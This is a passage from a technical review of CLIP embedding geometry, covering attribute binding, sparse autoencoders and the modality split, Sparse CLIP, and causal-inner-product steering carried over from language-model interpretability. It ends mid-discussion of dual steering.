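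Kang and colleagues also say that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't repair them, but the linear map contradicts this for binding. Their alternative, which is more useful than their proof, is to compare every image patch with every text token and train a small network to score the resulting table of cosines. This raised accuracy from 20 to 40 per cent on a colour-binding test where guessing scores 25 per cent. The gain fits Huang and colleagues' finding that patch vectors retain binding information that the class token loses.

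Narrower limits do apply to embeddings built by averaging, though not to every possible encoder. If an embedding averages k unrelated object vectors, exchanging two objects' attributes replaces only two of the k terms, so the cosine with the original drops by about 2/k. The drop is 1 for two objects but only 0.2 for ten. For nested descriptions encoded by averaging, Lo derives a drop of 2b⁻ᴰ, where b is the number of parts at each level and D is the number of levels.

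### How little the training loss rewards binding

Ordinary training gives CLIP little reason to align the pairing information in its two towers. To score "a red cube and a blue sphere" above a caption about a beach, a model only needs to recognise the words. Lo makes this precise for a simplified contrastive loss with one wrong caption per image. Let π be the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and π′ the rate at which the others happen to contain the same words as the right caption. Replacing a model's scores with ones that ignore word pairing increases the loss by at most

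(π + π′) log 2

plus a term that is tiny when other mismatches are easy to reject. If one wrong caption in 10,000 uses the same words, the first term is 0.00007. Even a model that systematically prefers the swapped caption pays only a small penalty, which may help explain why some models perform below chance. SigLIP, for example, scored 13 per cent on the colour-binding test of Kang and colleagues. The theorem limits the reward for binding but doesn't predict what a particular training run will learn.

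Koishigarina and colleagues also trained their linear map without deliberately swapped captions, and the results fit this account. Accuracy on CLEVR was still 95 per cent. There are only 192 combinations of coloured objects, so a caption's swapped version can easily appear in the same batch by chance. This rarely happens with COCO captions, and the map trained on them did worse without deliberate swaps, scoring 64 instead of 69 per cent on ARO's attribution test and 59 instead of 82 per cent on its relations test.

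## Whether a concept has the same direction in both encoders

A readout for "dog" can work on both images and captions even if adding a dog moves their embeddings in different directions. To measure these directions, several research groups have borrowed the sparse autoencoder (SAE) from work on language models. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and expresses each embedding as a sum of a few of them.

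An SAE trained on images and captions together usually learns one direction for "banana" in images and another for "banana" in captions. Researchers call this the modality split. We might expect a single direction for both if CLIP's two encoders shared their concept directions, but researchers disagree about whether the split reflects CLIP's geometry or the way SAEs learn.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding

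For an embedding x, an SAE computes

z = TopK( W_enc (x − b₀) + b ), x̂ = W_dec z + b₀

The first step turns the embedding into several thousand numbers and sets all but the K largest to zero. Most versions also replace negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the joint space, called a feature, and z contains the strength of each feature, called its activation. The second step adds up the active features to rebuild the embedding. Training adjusts the matrices and the biases b and b₀ to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over many embeddings. It needs no labels, and researchers interpret each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

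The embedding of a photograph of a red car might be written as b₀ + 0.4 d_red + 0.5 d_car plus a few more terms. This resembles the additive fit with ideal words, but it uses no predefined list of colours and objects.

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* trained SAEs on a million web embeddings from each of its six models, with about 20 active features per embedding. Standard SAEs explained 75 to 88 per cent of the embeddings. These shares and the squared errors add up to almost exactly 1, the squared length of an embedding, so the shares apparently include reconstruction of the mean. For CLIP on COCO, an SAE with only two features, one for the mean image and one for the mean caption, would already explain about 49 per cent by this measure, because that is the average cosine within a modality.

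### Features that respond to one modality

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, an autoregressive image-text model. They used 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions. At any given number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the embeddings more accurately than the older dictionary-learning methods tested.

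An SAE is informative about CLIP only if a second training run finds similar features. The team trained five SAEs on SigLIP 2 embeddings, each with 4,096 features and a different random seed, and matched features one to one between each pair of runs to maximize total similarity. The average similarity was only 0.16 across all features, but it was 0.92 among the 512 features that accounted for about 99 per cent of all activation. Frequently used features, such as "red" or "two women", therefore recur from run to run, while rare ones, such as "yaks", often don't. The most-used features also changed little when the team switched the training data from five images per caption to five captions per image.

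Each feature's modality score is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on captions. A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, and 0 means that only captions do. In all four models the scores clustered at the two extremes, and weighting features by their activation made the clustering much stronger. Almost all the activation therefore belongs to features that respond to a single modality.

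Image and caption features can still be related. The bridge score of image feature i and caption feature j is

Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢ × zⱼ over matching pairs) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

where zᵢ comes from the image and zⱼ from its caption. A high score requires the features to be active together and to point in similar directions. For example, a feature for pictures of surfboards had high scores with a whole cluster of features for captions about surfing. The formula has a simple meaning: apart from the bias terms, the bridge scores of all feature pairs add up to the average inner product of an image with its own caption. But that average also includes whatever all images share with all captions, which doesn't help the model to tell one caption from another. A feature that is active for every image can therefore have a high bridge score with one that is active for every caption.

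### How a threshold can split one direction

A feature can respond only to images even if its direction is not specific to images. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction as a linear classifier and tested how well it separated images from captions. Many features did little better than chance, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2, although almost all their activation came from one modality.

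The team attributes this to the step that keeps only the K largest activations. Suppose red things average 0.30 along the "red" direction in both modalities, but the modality gap adds 0.02 for images and subtracts 0.02 for captions. If an activation must be about 0.30 to be among the K largest, the feature for this direction will tend to be active for red photographs, at 0.32, and inactive for captions that mention red, at 0.28. The SAE then needs another feature to represent red in captions. The offset of 0.04 between modalities is small compared with the difference between red things and others, so the direction is still a poor guide to modality. Subtracting each modality's mean beforehand would remove the offset, and the feature would respond to photographs and captions in the same way.

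Papadimitriou and colleagues scaled the embeddings to length 1 but don't mention centring them, and their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply the same bias to both modalities. Such an SAE has to use some features to represent the difference between the mean image embedding and the mean caption embedding. This fits the finding that the features with the most activation often classified modality almost perfectly. Some of the split between image features and text features therefore reflects the modality gap.

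### Dictionaries that share features

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a split dictionary always implies the existence of a better-aligned one. They assume that no feature is active for both modalities, that activations are never negative, and that every image has a positive inner product with its caption. A short argument shows why the result holds. The inner product of an image and its caption is a sum over their active features, in which each term has the sign of dᵢ · dⱼ. If the sum is positive, at least one image feature dᵢ and one caption feature dⱼ must have a positive inner product ρ. With features of length 1, we can write

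dⱼ = ρ dᵢ + r

and add the remainder r to the dictionary. The caption now uses dᵢ and r in place of dⱼ, so it shares an active feature with its image, and the dictionary still rebuilds it exactly.

In this construction, the two features can have different directions as long as the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. However, the caption needs K + 1 active features instead of K, which favors the split dictionary when an SAE has a fixed budget of K. The theorem also allows one extra dictionary vector for every image-caption pair. For CC3M, a collection of captioned web images often used to train SAEs, that would mean about 2.8 million extra vectors, compared with 8,192 features in a typical SAE. The theorem therefore shows that an alternative to the split dictionary always exists, but it doesn't show that an SAE of ordinary size could avoid the split.

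To encourage shared features in practice, Kaushik and colleagues add a group-sparse loss. For an image with activations zᵢ and its caption with activations wᵢ, the loss is

Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

If "banana" activates one feature in the image and a different one in the caption, each with strength 1, the loss is 1 + 1 = 2, but it falls to √2 (about 1.41) if the image and caption activate the same feature. The method also masks features at random during training and learns a separate bias for each modality, which can replace mean-centring. On CLIP and on CLAP, a similar model for sound and text, the method produced more features that respond to both modalities and fewer that never respond.

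*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* instead starts from what it calls the Iso-Energy Assumption, that a concept shared by both modalities should have the same average squared activation in each. This requirement alone is weak, since a feature that represents "dog" in images and "car" in captions would meet it if both were equally common. The training loss is stricter because it rewards a high cosine similarity between an image's activations and its caption's.

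The paper first tests this loss on artificial embeddings with known directions. When shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities, the standard SAE's features matched the true activation pattern with an accuracy of 0.29, and the extra loss raised this to 0.52. When the directions differed, both versions scored about 0.82, so the loss did not produce false shared features. The standard SAE's low score in the first case means that an SAE can fail to find shared directions that exist.

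On the six real models, the extra loss barely changed reconstruction quality but moved more of the image-caption similarity onto features that respond to both modalities. The ratio of similarity from these features to similarity from single-modality features rose from 0.33 to 4.23 in CLIP ViT-B/32. The paper describes increases of more than tenfold across models, but in the other five the ratio rose by a factor of 1.6 to 4.

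The team then deleted all the single-modality features, which merged the image and caption embeddings into one cloud. Shifting their means alone had not done this. Retrieval barely worsened in five of the models, where the measure of lost recall was 0.02 or less, but the loss was 0.125 in CLIP ViT-B/32. These results are for the SAE's reconstructions of the embeddings, not the originals. Most features in the new dictionary responded to both modalities, while a few very active single-modality features behaved like constant biases. Centring the embeddings first should make many of these biases unnecessary.

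Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, argue against removing single-modality features, which they say carry useful information, such as repeated visual patterns in images or emotional tone in text. When they deleted the image-dominated coordinates of a large CLIP model, its image classification accuracy fell from 77.6 to 75.0 per cent. Deleting the same number of random coordinates lowered it to 75.7 per cent, so the image-dominated coordinates mattered only slightly more.

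### The two baseball features

Both training methods use one direction for a concept in both images and captions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that this ignores a difference between the encoders. They trained one SAE on embeddings of COCO images and another on embeddings of the captions, each with 8,192 features, of which eight are active at a time. To find features for the same concept, they looked for an image feature and a caption feature whose activations rise and fall together across matching image-caption pairs.

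One image feature and one caption feature both respond to baseball, and their activations have a correlation of 0.67. The cosine distance between their directions (1 minus the cosine) is 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. For two features that respond to policemen, the distance is 0.50, or 60 degrees. In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2, and in larger versions of all four, features with more strongly correlated activations were closer together, but even at correlations above 0.8 the distance was generally well above zero. Lee and colleagues call this difference in direction cross-modal feature heterogeneity and consider it a main cause of the modality split.

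They also prove that some concept must have different directions in the two encoders whenever the embeddings of matching images and captions don't coincide. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, although captions leave out much of what photographs show. Even under this assumption, the theorem guarantees only one such concept. It could be a feature that is always active and represents "being an image" or "being a caption", while "baseball" and every other concept have the same direction in both encoders.

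### The cost of sharing a direction

If the directions do differ, one feature can't rebuild both perfectly. Let φ be a concept's direction for images and ψ its direction for captions, both of length 1, with a cosine of ρ. The best single compromise lies halfway between them. Its cosine with each is √((1 + ρ)/2), so it captures a share of (1 + ρ)/2 of each direction's squared length and loses the rest:

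lost share = (1 − ρ)/2

For baseball, with ρ = 0.58, the direction halfway between the image and text directions is about 27 degrees from each and loses 21 per cent of the concept's squared length in both modalities. Using a separate feature for each modality loses nothing, so an SAE with enough capacity will split the concept if it is trained only to reconstruct accurately.

Lee and colleagues calculate, for a single concept, how much weight an extra loss needs before merging the concept's two directions becomes the better solution. For their version of the equal-energy loss, the threshold is 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), or 0.53 for baseball. For the group-sparse loss, it is 0.57 if the concept always has strength 1. At weights above 1.26, the best solution under the group-sparse loss is to switch the feature off. An extra loss with a small weight will therefore merge directions that nearly coincide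 and leave distant ones separate, which agrees with the artificial test in which the equal-energy loss created no false matches.

### What the distance of 0.42 measures

A distance between two SAE features equals the distance between two concept directions only if the SAEs recover those directions accurately. Lee and colleagues do not report the natural control, which is to train two SAEs on images alone with different random seeds, match their features by correlated activations, and measure the distances again.

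The closest available figures come from the repeated runs of Papadimitriou and colleagues. Similarity was 0.92 among the most-used features (a distance of 0.08) and 0.16 among all features (a distance of 0.84). They trained the SAEs on images and captions together and matched features by direction, which makes the features look as similar as possible. The comparison is therefore rough, but it lets us estimate how much random error could matter.

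Suppose each SAE finds a concept's direction with some random error, and the directions from two runs on the same modality have a cosine of q. The measured cosine between modalities is then q times the true cosine. If baseball were as stable as the most-used features, with q = 0.92, its measured cosine of 0.58 would imply a true cosine of 0.58/0.92 = 0.63, and the directions would still be 51 degrees apart. For random error to explain the whole difference, q would have to be as low as 0.58. Rare features may well be that unstable, but common ones probably aren't.

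The two features may also represent slightly different things. A correlation of 0.67 means that one feature's activation explains only 45 per cent of the variance in the other's. The image feature might respond to players and playing fields, for instance, and the caption feature to the vocabulary of the game. A concept's direction can also vary within one encoder. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) reports "fragmented linearity" in image embeddings, where a concept's direction depends on the kind of picture, though newer encoders come closer to a single direction. If a concept's direction differs between drawings and photographs, a difference between photographs and captions is less surprising.

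The modality gap could also explain the distance between the image and caption features for baseball. Lee and colleagues don't mention centring the embeddings. Their separate SAEs have bias terms that can absorb each modality's mean, but nothing forces the features to exclude it. If both features came from one shared baseball direction, with the image feature tilted 27 degrees towards the images' side of the gap and the caption feature tilted 27 degrees the other way, the tilts would produce the whole distance of 0.42. Schrodi and colleagues found effects of this size when they added the gap vector, a constant offset, to text vectors for single concepts. Removing each feature's component along the gap before measuring the distance would show how much of it comes from the offset.

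The evidence that the two directions partly agree is stronger than the evidence for a particular angle between them. The baseball features have a cosine of 0.58, far higher than two random directions would give in CLIP's 512 dimensions, so they are clearly related. They probably also differ somewhat, even after allowing for random error. We don't know how much of the remaining difference comes from the concept itself and how much from the modality gap or the SAEs.

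### Matching features after training

Lee and colleagues propose matching the features after training, without changing their directions. They train one SAE for each modality, compute the correlation between every image feature and every caption feature over matching pairs, and find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation. They then renumber the caption features so that each has the same number as its matching image feature. Because the directions don't change, reconstruction stays as accurate as before.

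The table gives their results for CLIP ViT-B/32, with all methods using the same total number of parameters and 32 active features. The retrieval and classification tests compare the lists of activations instead of the embeddings. The COCO columns give the percentage of searches in which the right result came first, and the ImageNet column gives zero-shot accuracy.

| Method | Squared error on COCO | COCO: find the caption | COCO: find the image | ImageNet |
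|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| With the equal-energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| With the group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

With matching, the separate SAEs scored more than twice as high on retrieval as every alternative, with no loss in reconstruction. But only the separate SAEs received the matching step, so the improvement could come from matching alone rather than from separate directions. An ordinary shared SAE with a modality split also contains image features and caption features that are active together, and matching those in the same way would provide the missing comparison.

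The shared SAE's results also show that its features are not completely split by modality. If an image and a caption share no active features, the cosine between their activations is zero, so caption retrieval with a completely split dictionary would be no better than chance. The shared SAE retrieved the right caption 6.1 per cent of the time in CLIP ViT-B/32 and 26.5 per cent of the time in the larger OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. In the larger model, matched separate SAEs were only slightly better at retrieving captions (27.4 per cent) and clearly worse on ImageNet (42.4 per cent, against 50.9 for the shared SAE). A standard SAE on a larger model can evidently learn many features that work for both modalities.

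The group-sparse loss gave the best ImageNet accuracy in six of the seven configurations that Lee and colleagues tried. It raised the squared error in the table above from 0.090 to 0.105, an increase of 1.5 per cent of an embedding's squared length. This is far less than the 21 per cent that a merged baseball feature loses according to the formula. The difference may arise because the method merges only some concepts, or because most merged features are closer together than the baseball ones. Other active features can also make up part of what a merged feature loses.

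The equal-energy loss did worse here than no extra loss, but the test doesn't fully reproduce the original method. *Cross-Modal Redundancy* used an SAE that picks features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones didn't, whereas Lee and colleagues added the loss to a standard TopK SAE. The choice of SAE may also matter in artificial data. Lee and colleagues found that a shared SAE recovers identical directions better than separate SAEs do, while the earlier test found that a standard SAE recovers them poorly.

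All these methods lose much of the information in the embeddings. Yi and colleagues report 63.3 per cent for the same model's original embeddings, more than twice the best ImageNet result in the table.

### Steering an image embedding with a feature

Adding a feature's direction to an image embedding should move the embedding towards images that contain the concept. Lee and colleagues tested this with the 80 kinds of object in COCO. For each kind, they found the caption feature whose average activation differed most between captions that mention the object and captions that don't. They added the direction of its partner in the image SAE to the embeddings of 100 photographs without the object, then searched the test set for the nearest images. With matched SAEs, the search returned more images of the object, and ranked them higher, than with either of the extra losses.

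The vector in this experiment comes from the image SAE, and the captions only help choose it. The result shows that the matching finds useful partners, but it doesn't measure how well a caption direction would have worked. The geometry suggests that a caption direction would be less efficient. If the baseball directions are 55 degrees apart, adding a caption feature of length 1 moves an image embedding 0.58 along the image direction for baseball and 0.81 perpendicular to it.

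*Cross-Modal Redundancy* tested a remedy for such sideways movement. Its example adds the embedding of the phrase "is not red but blue" to that of a ruby picture in order to find a sapphire. The phrase's embedding includes caption-only features, so the sum lands in a region that contains no real images. The remedy is to add only the part of the phrase's embedding that comes from features active in both modalities. On FashionIQ, a benchmark of clothing photographs with requested changes, the searches worked about as well as before, and the edited embeddings lay closer to those of real images. On a score where lower values mean closer, CLIP improved from 0.97 to 0.77 and SigLIP 2 from 0.99 to 0.61. The similar search results suggest that the caption-only part had done little harm to the ranking.

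### How classification survives different directions

CLIP classifies well even though its image and caption features may be more than 50 degrees apart. An example with two concepts shows when this difference matters.

Let the image direction for "dog" be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the one for "cat" be (0, 1, 0, 0). In the first arrangement, the caption directions are tilted into dimensions where both image directions are zero, with "dog" at (0.58, 0, 0.81, 0) and "cat" at (0, 0.58, 0, 0.81). In the second, they are rotated within the plane of the image directions, with "dog" at (0.58, 0.81, 0, 0) and "cat" at (−0.81, 0.58, 0, 0). Every caption direction has a cosine distance of 0.42 from its image direction, as in the baseball example. The table gives the cosines.

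| | First: "dog" | First: "cat" | Second: "dog" | Second: "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.81 |
| Photograph of a cat | 0 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The first arrangement classifies both photographs correctly, and the second labels the cat as a dog. So correct classification depends on whether a concept's caption direction leans towards another concept's image direction. The angle between the concept's own caption and image directions doesn't determine the result.

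The contrastive loss depends on the numbers in this table, so it penalises the second arrangement heavily and the first much less. Suppose the concept makes up only part of each embedding, with a strength of 0.5 in both the photograph and the caption. The right caption's cosine then exceeds the wrong one's by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.145, instead of 0.25 with identical directions. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, that is a lead of 14.5 points instead of 25, which still favours the right caption by about two million to one. Training can therefore leave the directions well apart in dimensions that make little difference to the scores. Harder choices, such as between two breeds of dog, start with a smaller lead, so they can tolerate less of this reduction.

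### Building shared features into training

All the SAEs above extract features from a model that has already been trained. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead changes CLIP's training so that the coordinates of the joint space themselves become sparse and shared. It adds a ReLU after the final projection, which sets negative coordinates to zero, and expands the joint space from 768 to 55,296 dimensions.

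With no negative coordinates, every term in the inner product Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ is zero or positive. An image and a caption can then have a high score only if they share active coordinates, and the lowest possible cosine is zero. The contrastive loss therefore pushes matching pairs to use the same coordinates and mismatched pairs to use different ones. The ReLU also rules out most rotations of the joint space, because they would make some coordinates negative. So individual coordinates can have a meaning that the standard loss doesn't give them.

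In small experiments, the ReLU alone lowered accuracy, and the extra dimensions alone did not help. The ReLU also worked better than keeping only the 512 largest coordinates or penalising the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, perhaps because it lets sparsity develop gradually during training. Qin and colleagues then trained two full-size versions of ViT-L/14 on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. Lowering the maximum value of CLIP's learned multiplier, 1/τ, made the embeddings sparser, though the team cannot fully explain why.

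| Model | Active coordinates | ImageNet | Average of six general benchmarks | COCO: find the caption | COCO: find the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP, same data | 100% | 78.0 | 75.1 | 62.7 | 45.5 |
| Sparse CLIP | 0.66% | 77.1 | 75.6 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Sparser version | 0.47% | 77.0 | 75.1 | 57.0 | 41.8 |

The first sparse model uses about 365 coordinates per embedding and classifies about as well as standard CLIP, but it is worse at retrieval. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because the sparse embeddings mostly represent the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several things. By contrast, lists of SAE activations lost more than half of CLIP ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy, though they also used far fewer active features.

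The coordinates are also somewhat easier to interpret. ImageNet photographs that activate the same coordinate in the sparser model have an average similarity of 0.559, as measured by OpenAI's CLIP. The average is 0.519 for features from an SAE trained on CLIP's image encoder and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole.

Sparse CLIP shows that a dual encoder can use the same coordinates for images and captions without losing much accuracy. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's original CLIP has shared directions, because Sparse CLIP's training almost forced the two encoders to share. But it rules out one explanation of the modality split, namely that images and captions are too different for any accurate model to describe them with the same features.

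## The text encoder as an output matrix: measuring a concept and steering it

When a concept has different directions in images and captions, the vector that detects it in an image may not be the best vector for adding it to an image. Language models have a similar problem, and the theory for them depends mainly on the softmax that turns inner products into probabilities. CLIP uses the same softmax, so much of the theory should apply to CLIP.

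### The same formula in both models

With λ for a language model's final hidden state and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of token y, the probability that y comes next is

P(y | text) = exp( λ·γ(y) ) / Σ exp( λ·γ(y′) ), summed over all tokens y′

For an image embedding x and a list of captions with embeddings y₁ to y_K, CLIP computes

P(caption k | image) = exp( x·yₖ/τ ) / Σⱼ exp( x·yⱼ/τ )

| Language model | CLIP choosing a caption |
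|---|---|
| Preceding text | Image |
| Final hidden state | Image embedding |
| Token | Caption |
| Unembedding vector | Caption embedding divided by the temperature |
| Unembedding matrix | Matrix with one row for each caption |

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) constructs such a matrix by stacking the text embeddings of the class labels.

A language model's output matrix has a fixed list of rows, 32,000 in LLaMA-2. CLIP's users choose the rows themselves, so a row can represent a whole phrase, but the probability of "a dog" depends on which other captions they include. CLIP's rows all have the same length, whereas a language model's rows can vary in length.

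CLIP differs most from a language model in that its loss applies the softmax in both directions, so either tower can supply the vocabulary for the other. A language model is not trained to identify the text that came before a given token.

### Measuring a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept's direction by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. If gender has a linear representation, then γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") point the same way. The softmax denominators cancel in a ratio of probabilities, so

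log [ P("queen") / P("king") ] = λ · ( γ("queen") − γ("king") )

The difference between the two unembedding vectors therefore measures gender in the hidden state. Adding it to the hidden state would make "queen" more likely relative to "king", but could also change other things.

Suppose that in two dimensions the step from "king" to "queen" is (1, 0) and the step from "king" to "King" is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but also raises the log-odds of "King" over "king" by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) still raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves the log-odds of "King" over "king" unchanged. The measurement vector (1, 0) and the intervention vector (1, −0.75) are therefore 37 degrees apart.

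An intervention vector must be perpendicular to the measurement vector of every concept that should stay the same. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely of each other, like gender and language. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, since a word can't be in both target languages at once.

Listing every separable concept is impractical, so the researchers use the vocabulary as a whole. They assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, learning that a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If γ_W is the measurement vector for a concept W, the intervention vector is then

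λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every token weighted equally. In the example, let the vocabulary be "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen", with "Queen" at the sum of the two steps from "king". Their covariance matrix has rows (0.34, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.16). Multiplying its inverse by (1, 0) gives (4, −3), which has the same direction as (1, −0.75).

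The same matrix defines the causal inner product of two unembedding directions a and b, aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b. Separable concepts are perpendicular under this inner product. Other inner products also have this property, because requiring perpendicularity leaves d free parameters in d dimensions. Park and colleagues chose the one with the simplest formula and say they have no principled reason to prefer it.

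### How well this works in language models

The team tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, with 4 to 63 word pairs for each. The pairs pointed in a common direction for every concept except the step from a thing to one of its parts, such as "bus" to "seats". Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male-to-female direction did not.

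To test steering, the team used 15 unfinished sentences that the model would complete with "king". Adding the gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but hardly changed those of "King" over "king". The second result is limited as independent evidence. The change in log-odds equals the added vector's inner product with γ("King") − γ("king"), so the result follows by algebra if capitalisation and gender are perpendicular under the causal inner product.

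The model's most likely words are more informative. After "Long live the", the most likely word changed from "king" to "Queen" and then "queen" as the steering grew stronger. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", it changed from "king" to "her" and then "woman", so the steering shifted gender but lost the meaning of "monarch".

Near-perpendicular directions are also weak evidence alone. Two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this problem and instead examines which pairs depart from perpendicularity. Across 28 language contrasts in three models, the departures matched known relationships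 between languages. Steering shifted the log-odds but gave only limited control over the generated text.

The ordinary inner product sometimes works too. Park and colleagues found that most separable concepts were roughly perpendicular under it in LLaMA-2, though not in Gemma-2B. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues that gradient descent can favour this arrangement even though the loss doesn't require it.

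### What CLIP needs for a causal inner product

Part of the reason for using a special inner product with language models doesn't apply to CLIP. Training determines a language model's vectors only up to an invertible linear transformation, which can change angles, but CLIP's unit-length embeddings are determined up to rotation, which preserves them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. CLIP fits a stricter version than language models do, one that treats fewer representations as equivalent.

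Separable concepts aren't necessarily perpendicular, even when angles are well defined. But if caption embeddings are exactly additive and have unit length, the step from blue to red is perpendicular to the step from car to bike. Adding the colour step to an image embedding would then leave the score difference between "a car" and "a bike" unchanged, without any correction from a covariance matrix. CLIP's caption embeddings are only partly additive, so a correction could still help.

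The causal inner product depends on a vocabulary. Training does not fix one for CLIP, so the user has to choose a set of example captions or images. Changing an image embedding changes its scores with captions, so steering images requires the covariance of caption embeddings, and steering captions requires the covariance of image embeddings. CLIP therefore has two causal inner products, one for each tower.

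The choice of examples can change the result considerably. Take the captions "a blue car", "a red car", "a blue bike" and "a red bike", and suppose they are additive. Colour and object are uncorrelated, so the formula gives a vector that changes only colour. Removing "a red bike" makes colour and object correlated, and the formula then gives a vector that also raises "bike" over "car", by half as much as it raises "red" over "blue". Web captions contain many such correlations. For example, people write about yellow bananas far more often than blue ones.

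A complete grid of combinations avoids the correlations but covers few dimensions. If the embeddings of 200 captions made from 10 colours and 20 objects are additive, they vary in at most 9 + 19 = 28 dimensions. Their 768 × 768 covariance matrix has no inverse, so the user has to restrict the calculation to those 28 dimensions or add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal.

Even a large and varied sample leaves some directions with little variance. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) computed separate covariance matrices for images and texts in several models and found that the variances drop sharply below about 10^−3.6. The inverse matrix multiplies a direction with that variance by about 4,000, and directions with smaller variance by even more. A small error in the measured concept direction could then dominate the steering vector.

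The steered embedding also no longer has length 1. Adding a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to an image embedding increases its length to 1.12. Scaling it back to 1 shrinks all the image's score differences by 11 per cent, including those for concepts that should have stayed the same. This rescaling keeps the captions in the same order but changes their probabilities.

Nobody appears to have tested the causal inner product on CLIP. Several studies whiten CLIP's embeddings, transforming them to have equal variance in every direction. But Levi and Gilboa whiten each modality with its own mean and covariance, which generally changes the image-text scores. The causal inner product corresponds to multiplying caption embeddings by Cov^−½ and image embeddings by Cov^½, which leaves the scores unchanged. Other studies use whitening for different purposes. *SCoCCA* (2026) whitens both modalities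 to find directions that are correlated between them, and *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) examines whether the length of a whitened embedding shows how typical an input is.

*Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) provides the closest test, comparing concept axes between separately trained CLIP models. It used 64 photographs from each of 49 CIFAR-100 classes and reduced both towers to 32 shared dimensions. Whitening raised the agreement between the models' axes from 0.72 to 0.77 for two models with the same architecture, and from 0.62 to 0.84 for two with different architectures. This suggests that covariance captures something the models share, but it doesn't show that a covariance-based vector would change one concept without changing others.

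### Two ways to interpolate

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) developed a method and tested it on MetaCLIP-2, a CLIP-type model. They treat two vectors as close when they produce similar probabilities, even if the vectors are far apart. Captions replace the preceding text and images replace the vocabulary, so here λ is a caption embedding and each γ is an image embedding. They also apply the model's temperature.

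The theory gives every caption a second position, called its dual coordinate:

φ(λ) = Σ P(image | λ) γ(image)

A caption's dual coordinate is the average of the image embeddings, weighted by how probable each image is given that caption. The dual coordinate of "a photo of one cat" is near the embeddings of cat pictures, although the caption's own embedding lies among those of other captions.

We can therefore move from one caption to another in two ways. Primal interpolation follows a straight line between the caption embeddings, and dual interpolation follows a straight line between their dual coordinates. Suppose there are three pictures, with these invented probabilities in per cent:

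| | Black dog | White dog | Black-and-white dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption "a black dog" | 80 | 1 | 19 |
| Caption "a white dog" | 1 | 80 | 19 |
| Primal midpoint | 24 | 24 | 52 |
| Dual midpoint | 40.5 | 40.5 | 19 |

The primal midpoint averages the scores, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A picture that is unlikely for even one of the captions loses most of its probability, so this midpoint favours pictures that fit both. The dual midpoint averages the probabilities and keeps pictures that fit either caption. Park and colleagues compare the primal midpoint to AND and the dual midpoint to OR.

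They found this contrast in MetaCLIP-2 with the same two captions. A picture of a black-and-white dog was much more probable at the primal midpoint than at either end, while pictures of the black dog and the white dog remained likely at the dual midpoint. The dual midpoint matches a mixture's average image embedding, but with many more pictures than dimensions it may only approximate the mixture, because a softmax can't always produce the mixture's exact probabilities.

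### Steering in the dual space

Park and colleagues call the usual method of adding a probe vector β to an embedding Euclidean steering. The SAE experiments that added feature directions to image embeddings used this method. But a probe for captions measures them through an inner product, as the image embeddings do, so the researchers argue that it belongs with the images. Dual steering therefore adds it to the dual coordinate:

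φ(λ_new) = φ(λ) + tβ

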